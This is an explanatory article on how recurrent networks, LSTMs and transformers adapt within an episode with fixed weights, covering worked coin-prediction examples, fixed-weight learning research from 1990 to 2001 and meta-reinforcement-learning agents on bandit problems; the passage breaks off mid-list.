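# Recurrent memory and within-episode adaptation: how a network's behaviour can depend on its input history without further training

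## How a network with fixed weights can respond to its history

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another. It might turn past coin tosses into a forecast of the next toss, or a passage of text into a guess at the following word. How it does this depends on its weights, a large collection of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs suit the task. After training, developers usually freeze the weights and use the network for real tasks, a stage called deployment.

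Many networks have a memory, so earlier inputs can affect their output even when their weights are fixed. For example, a language model given the rules of an invented card game at the start of a conversation can apply them twenty messages later, although its weights have not changed. This is called within-episode adaptation. An episode is the period between two resets of the memory. A reset returns the memory to its starting value, erasing whatever the network picked up during the episode.

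### Two equations

The oldest and simplest design of this kind is the recurrent network, whose output depends on the current input and on the network's own previous state. The state (often "hidden state") is a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every time step and carries to the next one. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write such a network as a pair of functions:

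y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t-1})  (the output)

s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1})  (the next state)

Here x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the output, s_t is the state after that step, and w stands for all the weights. w has no time index because the weights are the same at every step, while the state is updated each time. Two identical inputs can therefore produce different outputs if different states precede them, and those states will differ if the earlier inputs differed in some way that g_w preserves.

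In a basic recurrent network, g_w multiplies the old state by one matrix of weights and the new input by another, adds the two results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The starting state is usually all zeros.

The two equations are deterministic, so the weights and the starting state fix the network's response to every possible sequence of inputs. Its response to any single input still depends on what came before it. Mikulik and colleagues call the resulting system a state machine, and say it can also be seen as "an adaptive policy or an online learning algorithm". Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over whether such networks "learn" after training comes from people considering only one of them.

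### A coin predictor, worked by hand

One of the tasks that Mikulik and colleagues used is small enough to do on paper. At the start of each episode, a computer picks a coin's probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The predictor is not given this value. On each of 20 turns, it outputs a probability of heads and then receives the result of the flip.

A good predictor needs to keep only two numbers, the count of heads h and the count of tosses n. Its forecast is (h+1)/(n+2), a formula known as Laplace's rule, which happens to be the best possible one for coins picked in this way. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, draw the predictor as a lattice of circles, one for each pair of counts, with arrows for heads and tails leading from circle to circle. Take the sequence heads, tails, heads:

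| Input | State (h, n) after the input | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| start signal | (0, 0) | 1/2 |
| heads | (1, 1) | 2/3 |
| tails | (1, 2) | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| heads | (2, 3) | 3/5 |

To fit this to the two equations, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then g adds x to h and 1 to n. The function f uses the old state and the new toss, so after each toss it returns (h+x+1)/(n+3). The input "heads" appears twice in the table. The same formula gives a forecast of 2/3 the first time and 3/5 the second, because h and n have changed. The instruction to add one and the constants in the formula correspond to the weights, and they stay the same throughout.

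The state is a summary that omits the order of the tosses, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both end at (1, 2). Omitting the order doesn't worsen predictions in this task, because the order carries no information about the bias. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything needed for the best prediction a sufficient statistic.

Resetting the predictor returns its state to (0, 0) and its forecast to 1/2, erasing the information it had gathered about the last coin. The counting rule it uses to gather that information doesn't change, so if the next three tosses are heads, tails, heads, the forecasts will go through the same four values as before.

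Leaving out a reset can also distort later predictions. Suppose one coin has given 16 heads in 20 tosses and someone swaps it for another without clearing the counts. The predictor starts with a probability of heads of 17/22, about 0.77, for the new coin. If that coin then lands tails five times in a row, the predictor still gives heads a probability of 17/27, or 0.63, whereas one that started with cleared counts would give 1/7, or 0.14. The program that runs the network normally decides when to reset, so it has to identify correctly where one task ends and the next begins.

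A network without memory has only a shortened form of the first equation, y_t = f_w(x_t), so it can respond only to the latest toss. With coins picked as above, its best policy is to answer 2/3 after any heads and 1/3 after any tails. For the sequence heads, tails, heads, it would answer 1/2 before the first toss, then 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. After nineteen heads in a row it would still answer 2/3, while the counter would answer 20/21. Further training would not help, because the network has no information about the earlier tosses. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives a formal argument that the best possible predictor requires memory.

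As a middle case, Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that had no state but received a window of recent observations at every step. With short windows, these networks did much worse than a recurrent network. When the window was as long as the whole episode, performance recovered almost fully on some tasks but levelled off on others. So a network can manage without a state if it receives the history again at every step, which is roughly how a transformer works.

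### What training changes, and when

A network can learn the counting rule through training, without anyone writing it in by hand. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure as a loop of four steps. Each pass resets the network's memory, draws a task at random (here, a coin with some bias), generates one or more sequences from that task, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error on those sequences.

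The last step is the work of an optimiser, a separate piece of software that runs during training. It needs a score to work with, which engineers call the loss. For a forecaster the standard loss is the sum of −log p over all the tosses, where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. The optimiser then computes the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small distance downhill:

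w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. In a recurrent network an early state affects all the later outputs, so the calculation has to trace errors backwards from the last time step to the first. This is backpropagation through time.

The procedure has to run over many episodes because a single episode could easily push the weights the wrong way. On heads, tails, heads, for example, the counter gives the three results probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, for a loss of log 12, or 2.48. A predictor that always gives 1/2 has a lower loss of log 8, or 2.08. On three heads in a row, the counter's loss is log 4, or 1.39, against the same 2.08, and lopsided runs like that are common when many of the coins are lopsided. Averaged over all coins and all sequences of three tosses, the counter's loss is 1.94, compared with 2.08 for the other predictor.

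The variety of the coins matters as much as their number. Genewein and colleagues also consider a task with a single coin whose bias is always 0.2, so the best predictor is a constant. A network trained only on this task could store that constant in its weights and ignore the tosses. When the bias changes between episodes and the memory starts empty each time, the network can reduce its loss below that of the best constant only by estimating the bias from the tosses. Training a network on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly is called meta-learning.

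Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020), in *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, distinguish an outer level of learning, which concerns many tasks, from an inner level, which concerns one. In a recurrent network, the outer learning is the optimiser's adjustment of the weights w, and the inner learning is the change in the state s under the rule g_w. During training, the state changes at every toss and the weights change after every batch of sequences. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the state keeps changing under the same rule.

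Adaptation within an episode is much faster than training. Genewein and colleagues trained their coin predictors for 1,000 optimiser steps, each on 256 sequences of 100 tosses, for a total of 25.6 million tosses. A trained network then adapts to a new coin within a few dozen tosses. It does so, in their words, "via its activations only", meaning through the numbers it computes as it runs. This adaptation needs only the next input, without an optimiser or a separate score.

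In tasks that involve action, an episode often contains several attempts, called trials. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot cook that has practised in many kitchens and must find out which cupboard holds the pots in an unfamiliar one. The kitchen is the task, and each dinner could be a trial. The robot has to keep its memory from one dinner to the next to avoid searching for the pots again. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this arrangement for simulated agents, in which the environment returns to its starting position between attempts but the agent's state carries over. Terminology varies in this literature. Beck and colleagues use "trial" for the whole stay in one kitchen and "episode" for a single attempt within it, the reverse of the definitions above.

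### How an LSTM holds information

Hanada estimates that a basic recurrent network typically loses information within about ten steps. The network multiplies its state by the same weights at every step, so the trace of an early input shrinks by a similar factor each time. If that factor is one half, about a thousandth of the trace is left after ten steps. The gradient shrinks in the same way as it passes backwards through the steps, which makes it hard to train the network to retain useful early inputs.

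The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network that deals with this by adding memory cells and controls on access to them. Each cell holds a number. At every step the network computes three gates, which are values between 0 and 1, from the current input and its previous hidden state. The cell then updates as follows:

new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate value

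The third gate, the output gate, sets how much of the cell's content affects the rest of the network at that moment. While the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the cell's number stays the same. How long information lasts depends heavily on how close the forget gate is to 1. With the forget gate at 0.9, a stored value of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps and to 0.005 after fifty. At 0.999, it is still 0.95 after fifty steps. Hanada puts the working range of a well-trained LSTM at several hundred steps, and *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, puts it at more than 1,000.

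The weights that produce the gates are fixed, like all the others, but the gates' values change with the input, so the same weights can keep one item and overwrite another.

Such cells can count, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. A cell holds a number when its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, adds to it when both are 1, and clears it when both are 0. Two such cells would be enough for the coin predictor, one counting heads and the other counting tosses. To see whether training finds this solution, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the networks learned to use particular cells as counters. After training on strings with up to 100 of each letter, the LSTM judged strings correctly up to 256 of each, then began to accept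 strings with one b too many. Its counts were slightly inexact because its gates never quite reached 0 or 1, so a cell might go up by 0.99 and down by 0.98.

Ortega and colleagues did the corresponding experiment with coins. They trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted the movement of its memory in two dimensions. The plot closely resembles the lattice of counts they had drawn from theory.

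### How a transformer gets a similar effect

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer has a context, the text or record of interaction available to it when it produces its next output, rather than a state vector that it overwrites at each step. In an operation called attention, it computes a query for each new token (roughly a word or part of one) and compares the query with a key for each token so far. The comparison gives every token a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and the result is an average of the tokens' values weighted by those shares. Trained weights determine how a token turns into a query, a key and a value, and these weights stay the same from one conversation to the next even though the tokens differ.

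In the coin predictor, attention over past inputs can replace a running count. In one construction, heads has the value 1, tails 0, and the start signal 1/2. Each toss gets an equal share of attention, and the start signal gets twice that share. After heads, tails, heads, the shares are 2/5 for the start signal and 1/5 for each toss, so the weighted average is 2/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/5 = 3/5. For any sequence of n tosses with h heads, the result is (h+1)/(n+2). This is the same formula the counter uses, but the network doesn't carry h or n from one step to the next. The construction is hypothetical, and a trained transformer may well reach the same forecast another way.

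In practice, software avoids repeating the whole calculation for every token by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The model then computes keys and values only for the new token and reuses the rest (*Beyond Speedup*, 2026). The cache makes the transformer's resemblance to a recurrent network easy to see. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) rewrite the transformer in recurrent form, with the stored keys and values as its state. This state gains an entry for each new token, so it grows with the text, whereas an LSTM must fit everything into a fixed number of cells. They add that the argument does not depend on the cache, which only saves computation.

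A trained LSTM and a trained transformer can hold much the same information. Genewein and colleagues trained one of each on the coin task. In each network, the two main directions in which internal activity varied corresponded to the number of tosses so far and the ratio of heads to tails.

### Three questions to ask of any such system

Suppose a company's assistant has stopped including greetings in its emails because a customer complained about them last week. The complaint might still be in the assistant's context, or in a file of notes that the software reads before each reply. Or the company might have trained the model on last week's conversations. The emails look the same in each case, so telling the cases apart requires knowing where the information is stored, what rule updates it, and when it is erased.

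| Arrangement | Where is it stored? | What rule updates it? | When is it erased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, including the LSTM | In the state | The trained function g_w, at every input | At a reset, or earlier if new inputs displace it |
| Transformer | In the context and its cache | Each new token adds an entry | When the context ends or the text drops out of it |
| Agent with a notes file | In a store outside the network | Explicit commands to write, revise or delete | When someone or something deletes the entry |
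| Further training | In the weights, or in parameters added to them | An optimiser, or another learning rule | When someone restores the old values or later training overwrites them |

Where information is stored determines who can inspect it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory stored as visible, editable units, such as written notes, from memory stored in a model's parameters. Anyone can find and delete the line "this customer dislikes greetings" in a notes file, but a table of weights has no corresponding line. An LSTM's state is no easier to read than its weights, but it is easy to clear. There are also intermediate forms, such as adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers attach to a model without changing its original weights. In a system with an adapter, the statement that "the model's weights are frozen" can be true even while the adapter's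 parameters are changing.

In a recurrent network, training produces the rule g_w, so the network's designers may not know what the rule keeps. With a notes file, the operations are explicit. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves entries from a store before it acts and writes to the store afterwards, without any update to the weights. But if a language model decides what to write down, its trained weights still strongly influence what the store will contain.

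Erasure is the easiest of the three for an outside observer to misjudge. According to *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, key-value caches usually last for a session, while edits to the weights can persist across sessions. Starting a new conversation is therefore a partial test of where the information is stored. If the assistant goes back to writing greetings, the complaint was in the context. If it doesn't, the complaint could be in the notes file or the weights, and someone has to empty the file to find out which. Clearing the context doesn't remove the information for good if a copy of the text survives, since the same weights will respond to that text in the same way if it is put back.

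## Recurrent networks that learn new functions with fixed weights (1990–2001)

The coin predictor estimates one quantity with a simple formula. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved the much more general result that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms that normally work by changing a network's weights. Their theorem covers most of the networks and algorithms in use at the time. They argued that a system can therefore show learning behaviour without any of its connections changing in strength. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learns by backpropagation, the standard way of computing a gradient, into one with fixed weights.

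### Turning a weight into a signal

The smallest case is a single connection with weight w, which turns an input x into an output y = w × x. Ordinary training compares y with the correct answer d after each example and adjusts the weight:

new w = old w + ½ × (d − y) × x

Suppose the correct answer is always 0.8 times x, the weight starts at 0 and every x is 1. The outputs are then 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the error halves each time.

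Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, convert such a connection into a fixed-weight network in four steps:

1. Treat the learning rule as a function. Its inputs are x, y, the error and the old weight, and its output is the new weight.
2. Replace the rule with a neural network that computes this function. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, so a suitable one exists, and its own weights never need to change. It needs the old value of w as an input, so its output has to loop back to it.
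3. Replace the connection with a unit that multiplies two signals, x and the number arriving from the loop.
4. If the hardware has no such unit, replace it with a small network of ordinary neurons. An ordinary neuron can only multiply signals by fixed weights and add up the results, so multiplying one signal by another takes several of them.

The former weight is now a state. Ignoring some details of timing, it follows the rule s_t = s_{t-1} + ½ × (d_t − s_{t-1} × x_t) × x_t, and the outputs are again 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The factor ½ and the form of the rule are in the fixed weights, while the loop holds what the network has learned about this particular function. Resetting the state to 0 erases what it has learned.

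Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, compare the circulating signals to short-term memory in animals, and the fixed input–output mapping of a conventional network to long-term memory. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, had already concluded that understanding a real nervous system might require measuring fixed parameters spread throughout it.

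Learning through signals instead of weight changes also had an engineering motive, because changing the weights in an optical computer is slow. The weights can be grey levels on a piece of film that dims the light passing through. According to Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, signals cross such a device in nanoseconds, while changing the weights takes milliseconds even on an adjustable screen.

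Fixing the weights makes the network larger. Younger and Redd's fixed-weight version of a network with a single adjustable connection needed 29 neurons and 100 connections. A circuit that only multiplies two signals took 13 neurons and 30 connections. The converted network learned a new function in 13 steps on average, about as fast as ordinary backpropagation. Cotter and Conwell (1993), in *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks*, fed in the variable weights of one special type of network as inputs and only doubled the number of neurons.

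The theorem guarantees that suitable fixed weights exist but gives no method for finding them. Younger and Redd split backpropagation into small operations, trained or designed a small network for each, and joined the pieces by hand, which they describe as slow and prone to errors. The resulting network also cannot outperform the algorithm they copied.

### Starting from a very poor learner

In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a network's learning algorithm instead of designing it by hand. They reasoned that if some recurrent networks contain a good learning algorithm, then one with random weights contains a very poor one, which training can improve. Earlier researchers had searched for learning rules with genetic algorithms, which try many variants and keep the best. That takes too much computation when a network has thousands of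 weights. But a recurrent network's error changes smoothly with its weights, so an optimiser can compute which way to move all of them at once.

The training data made this meta-learning, and the optimiser needed no modification. Hochreiter and colleagues used sequences of examples from many functions, one function per sequence, and reset the network after each sequence. As with the coins of varying bias, the network had to infer from the examples which function had produced them.

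At each step the network receives the current arguments and the correct answer for the previous arguments, and must produce the answer for the current ones. If it received the current answer, it could score perfectly by copying that answer to its output, without learning anything about the function. Copying the previous answer doesn't solve the task, but the network can use that answer to learn about the function if it has retained the arguments that went with it.

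Boolean functions show how this works. They take two arguments, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of arguments and two possible answers for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions, among them AND, OR and XOR. Suppose the hidden function is AND, which returns 1 only when both arguments are 1:

| Step | Current arguments | Previous answer | Functions still possible | Best output |
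|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | none | 16 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 |

The network can answer with certainty at step 3 because the pair has appeared before, but even a perfect learner has to guess at step 4 because the pair is new.

### Why the LSTM succeeded

Hochreiter and colleagues first compared several designs on 14 of the 16 functions, leaving out XOR and its opposite, which a single neuron can't compute. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the output and the correct answer. A network that always answers 1/2 has an error of 0.25.

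| Network | Hidden units | Passes through the training data | Test error | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman network (an early recurrent design) | 15 | 5,000 | not given | No |
| Fully recurrent, errors traced back two steps | 20 | 40,000 | not given | No |
| Fully recurrent, real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 20,000 | 0.21 | No |
| LSTM | 6, plus 6 memory cells | 1,000 | 0.038 | Yes |

The 20-unit network's failure is weak evidence against its design, because an optimiser limited to the previous two steps provides little training signal for remembering information longer than that. Real-time recurrent learning has no such cut-off, but the network trained with it did barely better than constant guessing.

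Hochreiter and colleagues explain the difference with an argument about order. Every example in a sequence carries the same amount of information about the function, so swapping an early example with a late one should not affect how much the final output depends on each. That requires the step from one state to the next to preserve the trace of earlier inputs, neither shrinking nor stretching it on average. In the simplest case:

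|∂s_{l+1} / ∂s_l| = 1

An LSTM's memory cell meets the condition by design because its loop has a weight of exactly 1. The cells in these experiments had input and output gates but no forget gate, so a stored number stayed unchanged until something was added to it or the program reset the network. Younger and colleagues say the input gate was just as necessary, because the network also has to learn when to keep new information out.

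### How fast the trained networks learned

The LSTM then learned two harder families. The semi-linear functions have the form ½ × (1 + tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃)), a smooth S-shaped curve in two variables with three hidden parameters. The quadratics have six:

a x₁² + b x₂² + c x₁x₂ + d x₁ + e x₂ + f

The parameters in both families were random numbers between −1 and 1. For the quadratics, Hochreiter and colleagues scaled the answers to lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and used a larger network, with 12 memory cells, a second hidden layer of 40 units and 5,373 weights in all.

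| Family | Examples per function in training | Passes through the training data | Test error | Examples needed for a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Boolean | 64 | 1,000 | 0.038 | 6 |
| 16 Boolean | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 6 |
| Semi-linear | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 100, later 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

The two 2001 papers differ slightly on the last column. Younger and colleagues give about ten examples for the 16 Boolean functions. For the quadratics, their abstract gives 30, but their table gives 35. Small differences are unsurprising because deciding when a network has "learned" a function takes some judgement.

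About two thirds of the network's Boolean error of 0.0058 was unavoidable, assuming that all functions and all pairs of arguments are equally likely. After n examples, the chance that the next pair is new is (3/4)ⁿ. A perfect learner has an expected error of 0.25 on a new pair and zero on a familiar one, so its total expected error is 0.25 × (1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + …), or almost exactly 1. Averaged over 256 steps, the lowest possible error is therefore 0.0039.

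The network had more room for improvement on the quadratic functions. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm that performed comparably, but someone who knew the formula could find the six coefficients from six well-chosen exact examples by solving linear equations. The network had to discover the form of the functions during training, and it still needed about six times as many examples.

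The Boolean learner's error stays nearly flat over time, except for spikes at steps 513, 770 and 1,027, where a new function begins. After each spike, the error falls again within a few examples. Younger and colleagues note that before training, the error would have been as high as the spikes throughout. Hochreiter and colleagues present this as prediction in a changing environment. However, they reset the network between sequences, so it didn't have to detect the change or discard information about the old function.

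### What the memory cells contained

Younger and colleagues examined the memory cells' outputs to see what the networks had stored. The Boolean learner used four on/off cells as a binary code, which gives exactly enough combinations for the 16 functions. The semi-linear learner kept three continuous values, matching the three parameters of that family. Nobody had specified how many quantities either network should store.

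The quadratic learner also kept continuous values, along with a signal roughly proportional to 1 divided by the step number. Younger and colleagues believe the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, which would speed up learning. Similarly, the tenth number in a running average moves the average a tenth of the way towards that number, and the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. Younger and colleagues did not test their explanation by altering the signal, so it remains a plausible guess.

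These codes also show how specialised the learners were. Four on–off cells can identify one of 16 known functions but cannot represent a seventeenth, and Younger and colleagues acknowledge that such a scheme works only for small sets. All the reported tests used new examples from the same family as the training data, so they provide no evidence that the quadratic learner could learn, say, a sine wave.

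Quick learning within an episode also depended on very long training beforehand. The quadratic learner trained on 128 functions per pass for 25,000 passes, a total of between 320 million and 3.2 billion examples, before it could learn a new function from 35 examples.

### Later networks designed to adapt with fixed weights

Theoretical work continued after 2001. For example, *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks* (2007) proves that such networks can classify signals that vary over time, despite noise and unknown parameters. But Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues pointed out in *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) that the earlier networks had to keep receiving correct answers, even during testing, to avoid losing what they had learned.

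Klos and colleagues added a second output, the context, so that the network could keep producing a new pattern after the teaching ended. The network learns to associate a context with each pattern it produces. In one experiment, they trained the output weights on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units and then froze the weights. The network next received its own error on a wave with an unfamiliar period and adjusted its activity until its output matched the wave. When they removed the error signal and held the context at its recent average, the network continued to produce the new wave because the held context kept it on the right pattern.

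Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, tried to make the 2001 approach work on a wider range of tasks. A recurrent network with N neurons has about N numbers in its state but about N² weights, so the weights can easily store solutions to the training tasks, while the state has little room to learn new ones. When they trained a standard recurrent learner on images of handwritten digits, it did badly on images of clothing. They then replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. All the LSTMs shared about 2,400 parameters, but each had its own state, and together these states held about 257,200 numbers.

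Kirsch and Schmidhuber first trained this system to imitate backpropagation on the digits. With its parameters frozen, a version without a hidden layer then learned to classify digits with 90% accuracy and clothing with 80%, although ordinary gradient descent did better. The states of the LSTMs serve as weights, much as the circulating signal did in 1990. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes a related family that uses a matrix as the state and explicitly treats its entries as the weights of a network.

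Capone and Falorsi, in *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (2026), return to the original construction to ask how animals can change their behaviour faster than their synapses seem likely to change. They first run an ordinary learning algorithm on a few tasks and record every weight update. They then train one network to reproduce the updates and another to compute outputs from inputs and the current weights. After this training, all the real connections stay fixed, and the first network's activity carries a set of "virtual weights" that the second receives as input.

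Capone and Falorsi also tested how much their networks' learning depends on multiplying one signal by another, the third step of the 1990s conversion. Neurons can approximate this through gain modulation, in which one input scales a neuron's response to another. The networks were trained on choosing among ten options, of which the even-numbered ones usually gave a reward, and then the rewards were switched to the odd-numbered ones. Networks with gain modulation learned the new arrangement about as well as the algorithm they had copied, often from less data, while those without it never learned to choose consistently well.

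## Recurrent agents that learn to play unfamiliar slot machines (2016)

The networks of 2001 received the correct answer after every guess. A gambler facing a row of unfamiliar slot machines gets less information, because each pull shows only what the chosen machine paid. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describe recurrent networks trained for this harder situation. Both groups used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The trained networks, usually called agents because they act, could find out which of several new machines paid best even with their weights frozen.

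### Bandit problems and regret

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms". In the simplest version, each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the player doesn't know the probabilities. Each pull serves two aims that can conflict, earning rewards and learning about the arms. Exploiting means pulling the arm that has looked best so far, while exploring means trying another in case it is better. The player needs to explore enough to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre arm, but not so much that they keep wasting pulls on bad ones.

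Regret measures what imperfect play costs:

R_T = Σ (μ* − μ_{a_t}), summed over the pulls t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, and μ_{a_t} is the average payoff of the arm pulled at step t. If two arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse one adds 0.5 to the regret, so 100 random pulls give an expected regret of 25. Bad luck on the better arm adds nothing, because the formula uses average payoffs instead of actual winnings.

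Researchers have designed many strategies for bandit problems. Suppose arm A has paid three times in four pulls, nobody has tried arm B, and every payoff probability was equally likely at the start. Laplace's rule then gives an estimated payoff probability of 4/6, or about 0.67, for A and 0.5 for B.

- The greedy strategy pulls the arm with the highest estimate, so it picks A. A variant called ε-greedy does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random.
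- UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus of c × √(2 log t / n) to each estimate, where t is the current step, n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm and c is an adjustable constant. Rarely pulled arms get a large bonus, so B's turn comes soon.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff probability for each arm, given the evidence, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In this example it picks B one time in three.
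- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of what further pulls might reveal. Picking the highest score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the best possible average result, if the arms are independent, play continues indefinitely and each later reward counts for a fixed fraction less. The exact scores are hard to compute, so Duan and colleagues used approximations.

### The shared design

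Neither group programmed any of these strategies into its network. At each step, the network receives its previous action and the reward that followed, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. In the 2001 design, which Wang and colleagues cite as their starting point, the network received the previous correct answer instead of the action and reward.

During training, the reward is both an input to the network and the score that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, in which the network also predicts its future reward. Training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted and less likely if it was worse. After training, the reward is still an input to the network but no longer affects the weights.

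As with the robot cook, the state carries over from one attempt to the next, and the program resets it only when the task changes. Duan and colleagues, like Beck and colleagues, use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.

Both groups trained the weights to increase the total reward over an agent's entire time on one task. This allows exploration to develop, because a pull that yields little reward can still raise the total if it reveals a better arm for later. Wang and colleagues also gave their bandit agents a bonus for varied choices early in training, but they reduced it to zero by the end, so a finished agent had to explore for the sake of later rewards.

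### Tests on new bandits

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, an LSTM with 48 units played two-armed bandits. Each arm's payoff probability was an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each episode lasted 100 pulls, and training lasted 20,000 episodes, or two million pulls. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 episodes with new bandits.

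The agent's regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling or UCB but higher than that of the Gittins index. Wang and colleagues trained agents with 100 different combinations of settings, chose the best five on half of the test episodes and reported their average on the other half, so these results describe successful training runs rather than typical ones.

Agents trained without the reward input performed no better than chance. Such an agent can still record in memory which arms it has pulled, but it receives no evidence about which arm is better, so it can't adapt to the bandit it is playing. Choosing arms at random gives about 17 units of regret per 100 pulls for bandits drawn in this way.

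Duan and colleagues tested larger bandits. Their network had 256 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new problems for some of their settings:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
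| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The trained network matched or slightly beat the hand-designed strategies over short runs. Duan and colleagues point out that most published algorithms are designed for low regret in the very long run, which leaves some room to beat them over a limited number of pulls.

With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network achieved only 88% of the Gittins strategy's gain over random play. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same type of network to imitate recorded games played by the Gittins strategy. The imitating network performed as well as the Gittins strategy, which showed that this type of network can play that well and that the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning.

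A good score isn't enough to identify a network's strategy. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers whose performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's choice probabilities depend only on a sufficient statistic of the history, such as the number of wins and losses on each arm. When the researchers changed the history but kept this statistic the same, the transformers' choice probabilities still changed.

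### What specialisation gains and costs

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in bandits with some regularity the agent could exploit. In one family, the two payoff probabilities always added up to 1, so a good left arm implied a bad right one. A win on the left was therefore the same evidence as a loss on the right, and the agent needed only one running tally, whereas independent arms require a separate tally for each.

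Wang and colleagues created four versions of this family. The probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium one, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one. In the fourth, the first probability could take any value from 0 to 1. After a single win, the chance that the winning arm is the better one is 90% in the easy version but only 60% in the hard one. They trained agents on each version and on independent arms, then tested every agent on all five types of bandit.

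On linked arms, agents trained on linked arms performed about as well as the Gittins index and better than the agent trained on independent arms. On independent arms, they all did worse than that agent. They may have done worse because they judged one arm by the other's payouts. For example, if the left arm has paid eight times in ten pulls, an agent trained on linked arms has good reason to treat the right arm as a poor one and ignore it. If the arms are independent, there is still a one in four chance that the right arm is better.

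Agents trained on the easy or medium version also did well when the probabilities could take any value, and they matched or slightly beat agents trained on the hard version when tested on that version. Training on the hard version transferred poorly to the others. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard version was difficult to solve in the first place.

### Paying for information

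Another experiment tested whether an agent would accept a lower reward in return for information. Each episode had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The target changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm paid a tenth of the target's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant the target was arm 2.

On the first pull, the eleventh arm looks like the worst choice. It pays 0.55 on average, while any of the others pays 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Over five pulls, however, it is well worth the cost:

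- Pulling the eleventh arm first and the target four times yields 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average.
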